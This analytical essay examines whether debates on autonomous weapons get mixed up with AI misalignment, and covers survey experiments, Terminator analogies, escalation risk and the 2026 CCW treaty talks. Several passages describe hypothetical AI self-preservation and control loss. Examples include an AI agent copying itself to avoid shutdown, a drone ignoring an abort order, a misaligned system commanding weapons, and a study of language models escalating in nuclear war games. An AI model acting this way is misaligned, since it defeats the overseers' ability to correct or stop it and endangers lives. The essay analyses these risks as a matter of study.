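The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individual readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about AI's existential risks, another only about its immediate harms and a third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years,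 and how much they would matter if they happened.

The table shows how ratings changed after people read the headlines about existential risk. The last column gives p-values that Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they ran. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Corrected p-value |
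|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
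| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the corrected p-value just missed the usual threshold. In the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category, the rating rose slightly. The published figures imply that the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction is possible but a fall of 0.42 is unlikely.

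Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. Their answers also formed two separate clusters, one for existential risks and one for immediate harms, which suggests that people don't treat all dangers from AI as a single threat.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as a refutation of the distraction claim. They do refute its simplest version, that people who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. But Richards and colleagues were writing about scarce money and legislative time, and a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose between problems. A rating scale doesn't capture that limit, because a participant can give every problem a ten.

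Another limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read about extinction with people who had read nothing. Critics often have in mind an editor who prints a story about extinction instead of one about biased policing software. To test that, researchers would need to compare readers of the two stories and count how often editors print the first in place of the second.

In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Emma Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, says the results count against the idea that such discussion distracts individuals, but leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

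The experiments also leave open whether talk of extinction distracts people from autonomous weapons. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss include bias, misinformation and job losses, which affect most readers much more directly than a drone in Ukraine does. Talk of extinction may therefore displace readers' concern about a distant war more easily than concern about their own jobs.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

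No published experiment appears to have tested whether stories about autonomous weapons make people worry more about misalignment, or whether stories about misalignment turn people against the weapons. Researchers call this kind of effect spillover. Claims that killer-robot headlines have made the public afraid of superintelligence, or the reverse, are therefore guesses.

A few studies come close to testing this. In the first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction slightly increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harms. This may be spillover, though the result was weaker in the third experiment. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment registered for May 2026, was designed to compare Americans' views of autonomous weapons with their views of AI judges, but that comparison doesn't show whether reading about one changes opinions of the other.

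*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. One was Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, and another, the neutral baseline, was a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious use of AI. That baseline makes sense for comparing arguments about existential risk, but it would hide any effect that reading about misuse has on worry about misalignment. If the *WIRED* article also raised that worry, the gap between the two groups would shrink and Russell's text would look less persuasive than it was.

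A proper test could give each of five groups a different short news story. In the first, an army's autonomous drone finds and destroys enemy trucks, as its commander intended. In the second, ordinary artillery destroys the same trucks. The third describes a drone that ignores an order to abort, and the fourth describes an AI agent at a bank that copies itself to another server to avoid being switched off. The control group reads about something unrelated, such as a new railway line.

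Everyone would then answer the same questions, including how likely an AI system in an office is to resist being shut down and whether governments should ban autonomous weapons. If readers of the obedient-drone story expected more resistance from office software than readers of the artillery story did, worry about weapons would have increased worry about misalignment. The comparison is with the artillery story because any report of war might make people more pessimistic in general. Comparing support for a weapons ban between readers of the bank story and the control group would show whether worry about misalignment also increases worry about weapons.

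The researchers could also show half the readers of the obedient-drone story a photograph of a quadcopter and the other half a still from *The Terminator*. Campaigners have complained about *Terminator* images for more than a decade, and this would test whether the images do any harm.

Spillover alone would not prove conflation, so participants would also have to explain their answers. The researchers judging the explanations should not know which story each participant had read.

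Such a study would need about 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 for the five stories, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support for a ban. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 8,000 people across their three experiments. Asking the same participants again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

The result is hard to predict. In the nine-country survey, seeing more risk in AI was linked to accepting its military use, so a frightening story about an AI system that escapes its owners might even increase support for autonomous weapons.

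## When is it right to link autonomous weapons with misalignment?

In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the threat it showed was "for real". His guest, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox, said the danger from AI did not look much like the film. Piper thought science fiction had damaged work on AI risk because people imagine robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns, and then dismiss the whole subject as ridiculous. Piper's own comparison was with the cigarette company Philip Morris.

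In the essay *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, the blogger skluug reduces the worry about misalignment to two premises: people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and this AI may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet, the rogue defence network in *The Terminator*.

The essay is most persuasive about Skynet's motive. Skynet doesn't hate people. In the first film it decides that they are all a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to switch it off. Alignment researchers worry that real systems could do the same. Researchers often complain that Hollywood's machines hate people, whereas a real misaligned system would harm people only because they were in its way, but this complaint doesn't apply to Skynet.

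Yglesias sided with skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies* (Slow Boring, April 2022). In his view, the danger in the films is the nuclear war that Skynet starts offscreen, not Arnold Schwarzenegger's android. He also liked that the films place the problem in military competition. The heroes of the second film destroy the research that leads to Skynet, but the third film reveals that they only delayed Skynet. Yglesias argued that armed forces won't stop such research while their rivals continue.

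Readers of skluug's essay disagreed about the impression people get when AI risk is compared to *Terminator*. One wrote that the films put the danger in androids, when it lies in intelligence itself, and that nearly all their running time goes to fights that people can win. In a follow-up, skluug called not dealing with the films' killer robots "the most glaring hole" in the essay, and conceded that someone who hears "yes, like *Terminator*" will probably picture a robot trampling on skulls, not researchers working on a technical problem. Another reader had found that the comparison made the danger feel real and that listeners easily set aside the time travel. Neither side had much evidence beyond its own conversations.

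Comparing the risk to *The Terminator* is fair if the speaker says which part of the film they mean. Yglesias suggests answering "Like the Terminator?" with "Basically!" and then immediately ruling out androids with shotguns. Without that qualification, the answer leads people back to picturing the armed android.

Both sides said little about why Skynet is so dangerous. In the films, people have connected it to everything and removed human decisions from strategic defence. A misaligned computer without missiles would have been a much smaller problem, so the plot contains a serious claim that arming a system makes its misalignment deadlier.

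### Solving one problem at a time

One way to test a link between the two problems is to ask whether solving one would affect the other. If every army gave up autonomous weapons, AI companies would still train general-purpose models with the same methods, so the models would be just as likely to acquire goals nobody intended. Solving alignment would not stop a warlord from using autonomous weapons either, because drones that did exactly what their owner wanted would still be useful to him.

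Solving either misalignment or the problem of autonomous weapons would not remove the other, but it might make the other smaller. In that case, it matters how many steps connect the two and how likely each step is.

The Skynet claim is fairly well justified. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has described a catastrophe in which AI systems seek influence. A Vox article that rejected the *Terminator* comparison took this to mean influence over people's minds. As skluug notes, Christiano replied that "controls the military" was a central example. Human soldiers can refuse an order or notice that something is wrong with it. If machines had replaced them, a misaligned system that gained command of those machines could use force without persuading anybody. Limits on autonomous weapons would deny the system that option but would not make it better aligned.

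Critics reply that such a system would not need purpose-built weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a superintelligence could instead break into critical systems, spread copies of itself through the internet, or persuade people to leave it switched on. One of skluug's readers imagined undetectable drones delivering a poison chosen by the system.

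That is a good objection for a superintelligence, but it is weaker for a system that can evade its operators and yet can't design a poison or manipulate a government. With a ready-made army of autonomous weapons, such a system could cause a massacre instead of a serious incident. It would have to be able to command the weapons, though, so a minefield would be no use to it.

### Weapons that learn

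Some autonomous weapons also have a technical link to misalignment because they run on trained software. The hypothetical drone that ignored an abort because its training rewarded kills was misaligned. Research on making AI systems accept correction would apply directly to that case, and so would research on unpredictable failures. Anthropic raised a version of the latter problem with the Pentagon in 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of models that perform worse when conditions differ from those in training. It proposes that AI safety researchers and arms control specialists work together to measure such risks, as scientists did for nuclear and biological weapons.

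Better training methods would make some autonomous weapons follow orders more reliably, but banning the weapons would not change how other AI systems are trained. Better training also would not help with weapons that follow a fixed script, or with commanders who choose unlawful targets.

### Cheap drones and mass killing

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought people worried about existential risk were neglecting autonomous weapons. He gave them three reasons to pay attention in the institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (November 2020): the weapons could kill on a massive scale, they could make large wars more likely, and governing them would be practice for governing more powerful AI.

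Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without an army's help. Small drones that hunt people could qualify. If each drone cost $100 and half of them failed, each death would cost $200, which Aguirre doubles to allow for delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, and the drones might fit in one shipping container.

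A commenter doubted the price, saying that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres and that models with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. The commenter added that the first explosions would warn everyone else, and that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given time. Aguirre replied that this assumed attacking drones would improve little, and that small states were a greater danger than terrorists.

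Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, checked the claim against a threshold of at least a million deaths, in several regions of the world, within a few years. They compared Aguirre's $40 million with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead, and concluded that swarms were probably somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. They also doubted that anyone could make enough drones. According to a 2019 forecast, the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

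That forecast now looks wrong. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia and Ukraine have both used large numbers of loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and cost $400 million, which a large state could afford. Production is therefore a weaker obstacle than it seemed, but the problems of range, delivery and defence remain. Maas and colleagues still have a reasonable case that autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon.

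Even if Aguirre is right about the numbers, this argument has nothing to do with misalignment, because every drone in it obeys orders. The title promised only to give people who fear catastrophes a second thing to fear, and the argument does that. Citing the death toll as evidence about what a misaligned system might do would conflate the two issues.

### Wars that nobody meant to start

In Aguirre's second argument, a commander needs to predict what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict it can also defeat it. Armies will therefore be tempted to let autonomous weapons improvise when they fight each other. Two such forces could react to each other in ways neither side foresaw, and too fast for anyone to step in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this with crashes in automated financial markets, but with lives lost instead of money.

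Aguirre then weighs the soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons might save against the added risk of nuclear war. The weapons would cause more deaths than they prevent if the increase in the probability of nuclear war, multiplied by the number of people it would kill, is greater than the number of soldiers saved. Aguirre assumes such a war would kill between one billion and seven billion people, and cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for its chance over the next few decades. Raising that chance by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%, would then cause between 500,000 and about 150 million deaths on average.

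The commenter supplied a figure for M. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives in thirty years. But if a nuclear war would kill four billion people, an increase of less than 0.02 percentage points in its probability would cancel that saving. The commenter accepted that the risk of escalation mattered more than the direct effects. The size of that risk, and whether the weapons would raise it at all, remained in dispute.

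The commenter expected clashes between machines to be easier to back away from, since fewer people would have died, and asked how weapons could seem so safe to use and yet so likely to start a large war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that governments may start more wars if fewer of their soldiers die, because such wars do them less political damage. Each clash could then be less likely to spread, even as the total risk of a large war rose. Nobody has good evidence on how large either effect is.

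The same paper points out that this danger doesn't require superhuman AI and gets worse as the weapons improve, so better machine learning can't remove it. Solving alignment wouldn't remove it either, because governments would find reliable weapons even more tempting.

Wars might make misalignment more dangerous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers don't fight each other directly. A government that is losing may deploy an AI system before testing it properly. It may give the system jobs that officials used to do, with access to secret data and authority to act. If the system then misbehaves, inspectors may be unable to reach it, or even to tell that AI was responsible.

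Kempkey and colleagues give counterarguments to each step. Commanders under fire may prefer equipment they know to be reliable. AI may help officials without replacing them, and satellite images may make conflict zones easier to watch. The argument also depends on smaller powers and armed groups obtaining highly capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues call the argument their most speculative hypothesis and don't try to quantify it. Connecting autonomous weapons with loss of control in this way also requires assuming that the weapons cause more wars. The link is weak because it depends on so many steps, although no single step is absurd.

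### Practice for a harder treaty

Aguirre thought a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both involve secrecy, rivalry between states, and systems that are hard to predict. Most AI researchers oppose an arms race in autonomous weapons, and few companies make money from the worst kinds, so Aguirre considered these weapons the easiest area for military powers to learn to cooperate in.

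The commenter asked what anyone had learned about AGI from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines and so prohibits one type of autonomous weapon. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better precedent. The commenter also feared that a ban on autonomous weapons would remove a chance to practise designing them responsibly. Aguirre replied that nobody was seriously proposing to ban them all, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal ones.

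Other critics made the more damaging objection that the first AGI might come from a company that wanted to do science or sell services, and that a treaty about warfare would be a poor tool for controlling it. Aguirre agreed that the weapons work would matter less as a precedent if AGI developed mainly in the private sector, and six years later, private companies are building the most capable systems.

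The two treaties would also need different inspections. To enforce a weapons treaty, inspectors would have to find out whether a drone can attack without a person's approval. To enforce a limit on dangerous AI, they would need to know which organizations have large numbers of advanced chips and what those organizations are training. Diplomats might gain useful habits and contacts from the first negotiation, but most of the technical work would have to start again.

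One critic worried that a weapons treaty would use up goodwill that governments and companies might later need for rules on AGI, but Aguirre expected each agreement to make the next one easier. Both effects are plausible, and a failed negotiation can also lead governments to expect later talks to fail. Aguirre's argument slightly strengthens the case for a weapons treaty but is not enough to justify one on its own.

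### Racing and safety work

Competition between states could worsen both problems. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would take time and money away from alignment research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the three, also argues that a race leaves less time to calm crises and negotiate agreements.

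Recent American policy provides some evidence that military competition has this effect. The Pentagon issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, wrote that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that he told commanders to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment".

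The meaning of that last phrase is uncertain, though critics have quoted it as an admission about AI safety. The sentences before it are about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, and "alignment" can also mean agreement between departments. Hegseth was clearer about testing. The US Air Force's Air University quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers in "test and evaluation" as operational risks. Testing guards against both weapons that hit the wrong target and systems that ignore their operators, so rushing it makes both more likely.

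A race to deploy drones is still different from a race to build superintelligence. A ban on autonomous weapons would remove one reason for states to compete over AI, but they would also want AI for spying, cyberattacks and economic growth, and companies would keep competing for customers. Autonomous weapons and misalignment are linked here because competition over AI contributes to both problems. An agreement that slowed this competition could help with both, whereas an agreement about drones would slow it only a little.

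Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the danger of misalignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China so that it could give up part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack before it fell too far behind. The lead would also improve safety only if the United States chose to slow down, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

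They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and behaviour. If they are right, Yglesias was too quick to treat the films' military rivalry as fixed, and American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

### AI and nuclear command

Nuclear command is the most direct route from misalignment to mass death with existing weapons. Maas and colleagues doubted that drone swarms could cause a global catastrophe, but they thought combining AI with nuclear weapons had far more potential to do so. Superintelligence is not necessary, because the weapons already exist and one bad decision could be enough.

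The United States and China have agreed that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons, which ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes as only a starting point. AI could still influence the decision by interpreting radar data, summarising intelligence or recommending a response. A president with a few minutes to decide may be unable to check the advice. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient".

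*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises. The models readily threatened to use nuclear weapons, but used them less often and rarely chose all-out nuclear war. In two games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stopped short of all-out war, but random escalation built into the simulation caused it anyway. No model made even a symbolic concession when losing. The paper suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in.

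If training did instil such a habit, it would count as misalignment, because no developer intended it. But a model in a game may also be playing a ruthless leader because it takes that to be its task, and none of the reported behaviour involved resisting human control. The experiment is a reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would defy their operators.

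Solving alignment would remove one source of bad advice, but a faulty sensor could still report missiles that aren't there, and an enemy could still feed the system false data.

This link also concerns a different kind of weapon. A missile that officers launch on a president's order isn't an autonomous weapon, even if software has convinced the president that an attack is under way. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore do little to reduce the danger. Autonomous weapons do enter the nuclear argument in *Against racing to AGI*, which warns that they could destroy an enemy's command posts or missiles before the enemy could retaliate. Fear of such an attack might tempt a government to strike first. But the attacking machines would be following orders, so the danger there is escalation rather than misalignment.

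*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) conflates several of these dangers. It claims that alignment failures become "existential threats" in military settings. Its early example is the Pentagon's Project Maven, where it says systems make targeting decisions faster than people can verify them. A targeting system that is too fast to check may kill many civilians, but its speed isn't evidence of misalignment, and its mistakes don't threaten humanity's existence. The claim about existential threats is much more plausible for a system with influence over nuclear weapons.

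### Which links hold?

| Claim | Would solving the weapons problem reduce misalignment or its harm? | Would solving misalignment reduce the danger from weapons? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound links** | | | |
| A misaligned system in command of armed machines could do more harm | Yes, by removing one means of harm | Yes, for machines under such a system's command | Direct, but a superintelligence might not need the machines |
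| Weapons with trained software can learn to ignore orders | Only in those weapons; training elsewhere stays the same | Yes, for weapons that learn | Direct |
| Misaligned AI could give leaders bad advice about nuclear war | Hardly, if the solution is a treaty on autonomous weapons | Yes, but sensor faults and hacking remain | Direct, through nuclear weapons that people launch |
| Racing leads armies and companies to neglect safety | A little, by removing one reason to race | Hardly; armies could still rush other tests | Shared cause; slowing the race would help with both |
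| **Weak links** | | | |
| A weapons treaty would be practice for governing AGI | Perhaps, through diplomatic experience | No | Indirect, and weaker if companies build AGI |
| Autonomous weapons cause more wars, and wars lead to loss of control | Perhaps | It would remove the last step, but not the wars | Long and speculative |
| **Plain confusions** | | | |
| Drones already kill without human approval, so AI is escaping control | No | No | None; the drones may be obeying orders |
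| Cheap drones could kill 100,000 people, so misaligned AI could kill everyone | No | No | None; the first claim is about people using working weapons |
| Aligned AI would make autonomous weapons safe | No | Only from disobedience, not from their owners | None for misuse |
| AI will be safe if nobody gives robots guns | Only by removing one means of harm | No | Mistakes the android for Skynet |

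## Has the mixing helped or hurt efforts to regulate autonomous weapons?

More than thirteen years after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, governments still have no treaty on autonomous weapons. Some researchers partly blame the campaign, either for presenting the weapons too dramatically or for copying methods that had worked against simpler weapons. A more straightforward explanation is that the United States and Russia don't want a treaty, and either can block one in the main forum for the talks.

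### How one state can block a treaty

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its five protocols contain the rules for particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A binding agreement on autonomous weapons would probably be a sixth protocol.

The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, note that this is only a tradition and that the convention would allow majority votes. The tradition serves a purpose, since a treaty that the main military powers accept will restrain more weapons than one they reject. But consensus gives those powers little reason to compromise, because they keep their present freedom if the talks fail.

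The subject reached the UN in 2013, when Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, asked governments to suspend at least the testing, production and use of autonomous weapons. CCW members held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. They asked the group to discuss the weapons and report back, but not to negotiate. In November 2019 they told it to consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework", which did not commit any member to a treaty. By the spring of 2020, 30 members supported a ban.

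### The November 2026 conference

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), they wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. They listed no specific prohibitions. The negotiators would start from a "set of elements" that the expert group agreed in September.

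CCW members took up the question at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the week. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

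By Thursday evening, every important part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Some delegates wanted to "consider and formulate" rules instead of negotiating them. On Friday afternoon the text called for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty gave up more wording overnight, and the protocol became "an instrument". At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither.

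The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the legal news site Jurist, the group of governmental experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft it. The group will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The members will decide after the drafting is finished.

The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention also had a mandate to "elaborate" its text, but that mandate specified a convention. The CCW's mandate specifies only "an instrument", and because it requires work "by consensus", any member can block the draft or, later, a decision to make it binding.

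Løvold openly favours a treaty, and this account of closed meetings rests partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but other reports agree on who objected. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, and that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons. A Swiss news report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* also lists the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate.

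Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both reactions are reasonable. The expert group can now draft an instrument, after years in which its job was to discuss and report. But Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026) reported that a legally binding agreement is out of reach for now.

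### Did campaigners make the weapons too frightening?

In 2023, Solovyeva and Hynek, of Charles University in Prague, tried to explain why a decade of campaigning had produced no ban on autonomous weapons. They use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival that calls for emergency measures. They think the campaign and its supporters took this too far, though not always on purpose, and made the weapons seem more urgent than a balanced expert debate would. They don't oppose a ban, but they argue that a strong stigma, which worked against landmines, backfires with weapons that are complicated and already familiar from films.

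They identify two ways this happened. In the first, which they call "hybridization", the cause's claims became less consistent as scientists, companies, UN officials and journalists joined it. Human Rights Watch defined "killer robots" by how they choose targets, while Amnesty International's definition covered only weapons that attack people. The Dutch peace group PAX said the weapons did not exist yet, but a website promoting the ban said they were "already here". Some supporters described them as weapons controlled by AI, while the ICRC said they did not have to use AI.

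These contradictions were real, and opponents used the uncertainty. In 2017 Russia told the CCW that the lack of "working samples" was the main problem in the discussion. China said in 2018 that the weapons still had no clear definition and that many countries believed they did not exist. But governments and armies also disagreed about definitions, so the campaign was not solely to blame. Rosert and Sauer report that by 2020 CCW participants had largely settled on a definition taken from American military policy.

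None of the contradictions concerns misalignment. People who disagree about whether a weapon must be able to kill, or whether it exists yet, are not claiming that it will pursue goals of its own.

The other mechanism is grafting, which means borrowing urgency from established fears and rules. The table shows which of Solovyeva and Hynek's examples involve misalignment.

| Example | What it ties the weapons to | Does it involve misalignment? |
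|---|---|---|
| News pictures of the Terminator | A film about machines that turn on people | Only by suggestion |
| Warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk | Fear that advanced AI could end humanity | Probably, but the quoted warnings don't mention autonomous weapons |
| The 2015 weapons letter and a 2017 list of AI principles | Fear of an arms race | No |
| *Slaughterbots* and a letter from health professionals | Weapons of mass destruction | No; people use working weapons to kill many others |
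| Warnings about racial and gender bias | Discrimination by software | Sometimes; training can instil a bias nobody intended, but deliberate ethnic killing is misuse |
| Comparisons with blinding lasers | An existing ban | No |

The warnings from Hawking and Musk are the most important case for judging conflation. Solovyeva and Hynek say that supporters of a ban tied their argument to fear of AI turning against people. They quote the two men's warnings, followed by the weapons letter's statement that a military AI arms race would be a bad idea, which doesn't suggest that the weapons would rebel. Showing that campaigners relied on this fear would require an example of someone arguing for the ban because AI might escape control. The closest example Solovyeva and Hynek give is a 2020 *Telegraph* headline reporting a warning that "killer robots" and AI could wipe out humanity.

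The *Terminator* pictures came mostly from journalists, and the campaign for a ban had rejected the comparison from the start. Stuart Russell tried to persuade reporters to stop using the pictures but said he had "failed miserably". Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge this, which weakens their case against the campaigners. They have good evidence that the public discussion was vivid and sometimes confused, but much less evidence that supporters of a ban mixed up autonomous weapons and misalignment.

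They end by suggesting an expert-led debate that aims for the lowest common denominator, the most that everyone will accept. Governments have since come close to trying this. The CCW's experts had been meeting for nine years when the 2026 conference ended, and Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator, according to Ziegler's excerpt. A less ambitious text was easier to agree on, but it left out the binding rules.

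### Lessons from landmines and blinding lasers

Rosert and Sauer also criticise the campaign, though they are closer to its side, since Sauer belongs to the robot arms control committee that Sharkey co-founded. They argue that campaigners copied a strategy from earlier weapons bans without allowing for how different autonomous weapons are. The table shows the main differences.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
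|---|---|---|---|
| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| Main legal objection | Unnecessary suffering | Failure to distinguish civilians from soldiers | Disputed; some uses could be lawful |
| What a ban would cover | Lasers designed to blind | A recognisable type of mine | A function that many different weapons could have |
| Governments that took the lead | Sweden and France, later joined by the United States | Canada | None by 2020; a group of seven by 2026 |
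| Result | CCW protocol in 1995 | Separate treaty in 1997 | Mandate to draft an instrument |

People who see a photograph of a child who lost a leg to a landmine immediately understand the case against landmines. A photograph can't show what is different about autonomous weapons, because a missile does the same damage whether a person or a computer chose its target. An inspector looking at the missile may also be unable to tell which one chooses the target.

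The campaign's early legal argument was that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer think this argument will weaken as the technology improves. They would put more weight on human dignity, arguing that a machine should not make life-and-death decisions however accurate it is. They also recommend asking for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, because the weapons to ban are so hard to define.

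The name "killer robots" has been called a "double-edged sword". It conveys danger and attracts reporters, but it also makes the weapons sound futuristic, which helps opponents call the talks premature. The history of blinding lasers shows how this can cause delay. Diplomats discussing lasers in the 1970s treated them as future weapons, less urgent than the napalm that had already burned people in Vietnam. The ban came two decades later, after the technology had advanced and the ICRC had held four expert meetings on what such lasers would do to soldiers' eyes.

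The landmine campaign shows that dramatic comparisons don't always backfire. Its supporters likened mines to weapons of mass destruction, citing among other things a "tendency toward loss of control", although nobody feared that a mine would develop its own goals. They also used photographs of victims and the fame of Princess Diana, and they got their treaty. Solovyeva and Hynek could fairly reply that everyone knew what a landmine was, but doing so would shift the blame from dramatic comparisons to the difficulty of defining autonomous weapons, which is closer to Rosert and Sauer's explanation.

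By November 2026, supporters of a treaty had fixed several of the weaknesses that Rosert and Sauer identified. In 2020 no government had taken the lead, and countries in the global South had not managed to form a coalition with Western ones. The group of seven took the lead and formed such a coalition. The campaign had also begun to ask for a duty of human control. Support seems to have grown well beyond the 30 states of 2020, although the figures are not quite comparable. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's latest count, but Jurist describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one.

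A better strategy may therefore have won more support, but it did not overcome the veto. Rosert and Sauer had recommended changing the CCW's voting practice for this reason. The 2026 mandate instead requires the experts to work by consensus.

### What the major powers wanted

Armies have practical reasons to want autonomous weapons, which need fewer people, can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and can react without waiting for an operator. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the United States also made a humanitarian argument, that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. A government that believes this will see a ban as a loss even if the public debate never mentions killer robots.

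The United States went from opposing a ban on blinding lasers to leading support for one. But the 1995 protocol required it to give up little. American negotiators secured a narrow ban on lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors. A serious treaty on autonomous weapons, by contrast, would restrict the autonomy that makes them attractive.

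Several major powers never agreed to the landmine ban. China, India and Russia stayed out of the negotiations, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the treaty. Supporters succeeded because Canada had moved the talks out of the CCW and into a forum where a two-thirds majority was enough to make decisions and only governments that supported a ban had full voting rights. The negotiators finished in 14 months.

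The powers' own interests explain the failure of November 2026 better than the campaign's language does. According to Løvold, Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations "of any kind". If so, a campaign with a less dramatic name and no famous supporters would have met the same refusal. The powers' interests do less to explain why so many other governments came to support a treaty. Those interests also aren't fixed, and the American change of policy on lasers shows that persuasion can sometimes work.

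### Science fiction and loss of control in official statements

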